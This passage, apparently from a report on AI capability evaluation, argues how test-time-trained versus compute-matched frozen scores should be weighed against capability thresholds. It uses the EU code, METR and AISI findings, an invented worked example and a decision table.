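Suppose a frozen model scores below a threshold and TTT raises its score above it. One view is that a threshold concerns what someone could achieve with the model, so the highest score within that person's resources counts, however it was produced. The EU code's elicitation rule supports this view. The opposing view is that, without a matched control, an adapted score can't be compared with frozen baselines or with a threshold that a developer set by looking at frozen scores. McFadyen and colleagues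 studied only frozen models, but they support the second view by recommending that model generations be compared at matched budgets, especially where safety or policy depends on the result.

The argument for using the highest score is strongest when a single success is conclusive. A Lean proof is valid however many attempts came before it, and a working cyberattack is just as harmful if training helped produce it. A matched control can't make the result safer either, because if a frozen model does equally well, more people could reproduce the attack.

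Whether an attempt is "affordable" depends on its cost and who has to pay. The EU code's rules on protecting model weights describe a non-state attacker as about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Epoch's entire $220,000 effort would fit within that budget, while a hobbyist might be able to afford only one $300 attempt. The same model could therefore be above a capability threshold for the professional group but not for the hobbyist.

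The highest score can also be too high because the best of 20 configurations owes part of its score to luck, so the developer should rerun that configuration on fresh attempts. An outsider may also lack the scorer. For example, someone who plans to attack a real network might have no copy to practise on, and so could not train on graded attempts. Frozen search with the same scorer has the same problem, so the possible lack of a scorer is not a reason to trust the frozen score more.

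Whether the comparability objection succeeds depends on the kind of threshold. Some thresholds are defined by an outcome, such as completing a particular kind of attack without help, and not by frozen scores. If an adapted model achieves that outcome, the lack of a compute-matched control is not a reason to ignore it.

A benchmark score is often only a stand-in for success at a real task. A developer might set the threshold at 50% because earlier frozen models that scored 50% could also carry out the real task. Test-time training could weaken that link, for example if the adapter learns quirks of the benchmark's scorer. A matched control wouldn't show whether this had happened, because it compares scores on the same benchmark. The developer would have to test the adapted model on something closer to the real task. Until then, the high score remains a warning that the model may be able to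 do that task.

Thresholds that refer to another model require matched tests. Under the EU code, a model can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and avoid some requirements, including independent external evaluation. One condition is that its scores on relevant benchmarks don't exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin.

In the invented case, suppose the reference model scored 45% with frozen search at 256 units. The new model appears to be nine points better if its adapted score of 54% is used for the comparison. At equal compute and without updates, it scores 46%, only one point higher than the reference model.

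That doesn't establish that the new model is safe. The developer should also run TTT on the reference model. If the reference model stays at 45%, the new model gains much more from adaptation, which the frozen scores didn't show. If the reference model rises to 53%, the two models are still similar, but the reference model was more capable than its original test suggested, and the developer may need to reconsider whether it was safe.

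METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If some of those scores had come from adapted models and others from frozen ones, part of the apparent trend could have come from a change in testing.

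When a capability threshold describes an outcome, an assessor should use the highest score that can be reproduced within the relevant actor's budget. The assessor should use compute-matched scores when the threshold refers to another model. The matched control is still useful for choosing safeguards under an outcome threshold.

### From two scores to a decision

The table assumes that the model has already scored below the threshold in an ordinary frozen test at a smaller budget. The adapted and frozen models then run at equal compute.

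| Result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both above the threshold | The original frozen test under-elicited the model | Raise the standard frozen budget, and choose safeguards that also cover people who can only query the model |
| Only the adapted model above | Access to weight updates matters at this budget | Treat the threshold as crossed for anyone who can train the model, and extend the frozen curve before relying on limits to fine-tuning |
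| Neither above, but the curves are still rising | Both scores are lower bounds | Increase the budget until the curves flatten or exceed what the relevant actor could afford |
| Neither above, and both curves are flat | The tested methods do not reach the threshold | Report the methods and budgets, and test again when better methods appear |
| Frozen model ahead | TTT is a poor use of this budget, or its tuning is poor | Use the frozen score for the threshold, and check the adapted arm's tuning |

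Increasing the budget may quickly become expensive. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of points. If a model is 12 points below a threshold and gains 3 points per doubling, it needs 16 times the budget to reach it. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough that more compute would not help a model solve harder tasks.

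A flat curve is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it describes only one way of using the model. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different software, tools or ways of dividing the compute could produce further gains. Weight updates might also produce gains, so two flat curves measured with frozen weights can't substitute for an adapted run.

The invented case shows why an "only the adapted model above" result requires testing the frozen model with more compute. At 256 units, the adapted model scores 54% and the frozen model 46%. The frozen model reaches the 50% threshold at about 780 units, or roughly $9.30 per task, while the adapted model reaches it at about 170 units, or $1.60. Closing the fine-tuning service would therefore add less than $8 per task to the cost of reaching the threshold, which would stop almost nobody, even though the scores at 256 units seem to support closing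 it. If the frozen model's score had stayed flat at 48% up to several hundred dollars per task, restricting access to training would have been much more useful.

The assessor also has to decide what counts as "above" the threshold. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% can be as large as 3.5 points. The 95% interval could run from 47% to 61% for the adapted score and from 39% to 53% for the frozen score. The 8-point gain is clear because the paired analysis removes much of the variation between tasks, but neither score is clearly above or below the 50% threshold. Distinguishing 54% from 50% could take about 600 tasks.

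A cautious rule, fixed before the test, is to treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval lies below it. The EU code applies a similar principle to comparisons with a safe reference model, requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. Under the cautious rule, both models in the invented case count as above the threshold at 256 units, so the developer needs safeguards that work even against people who cannot train the model.
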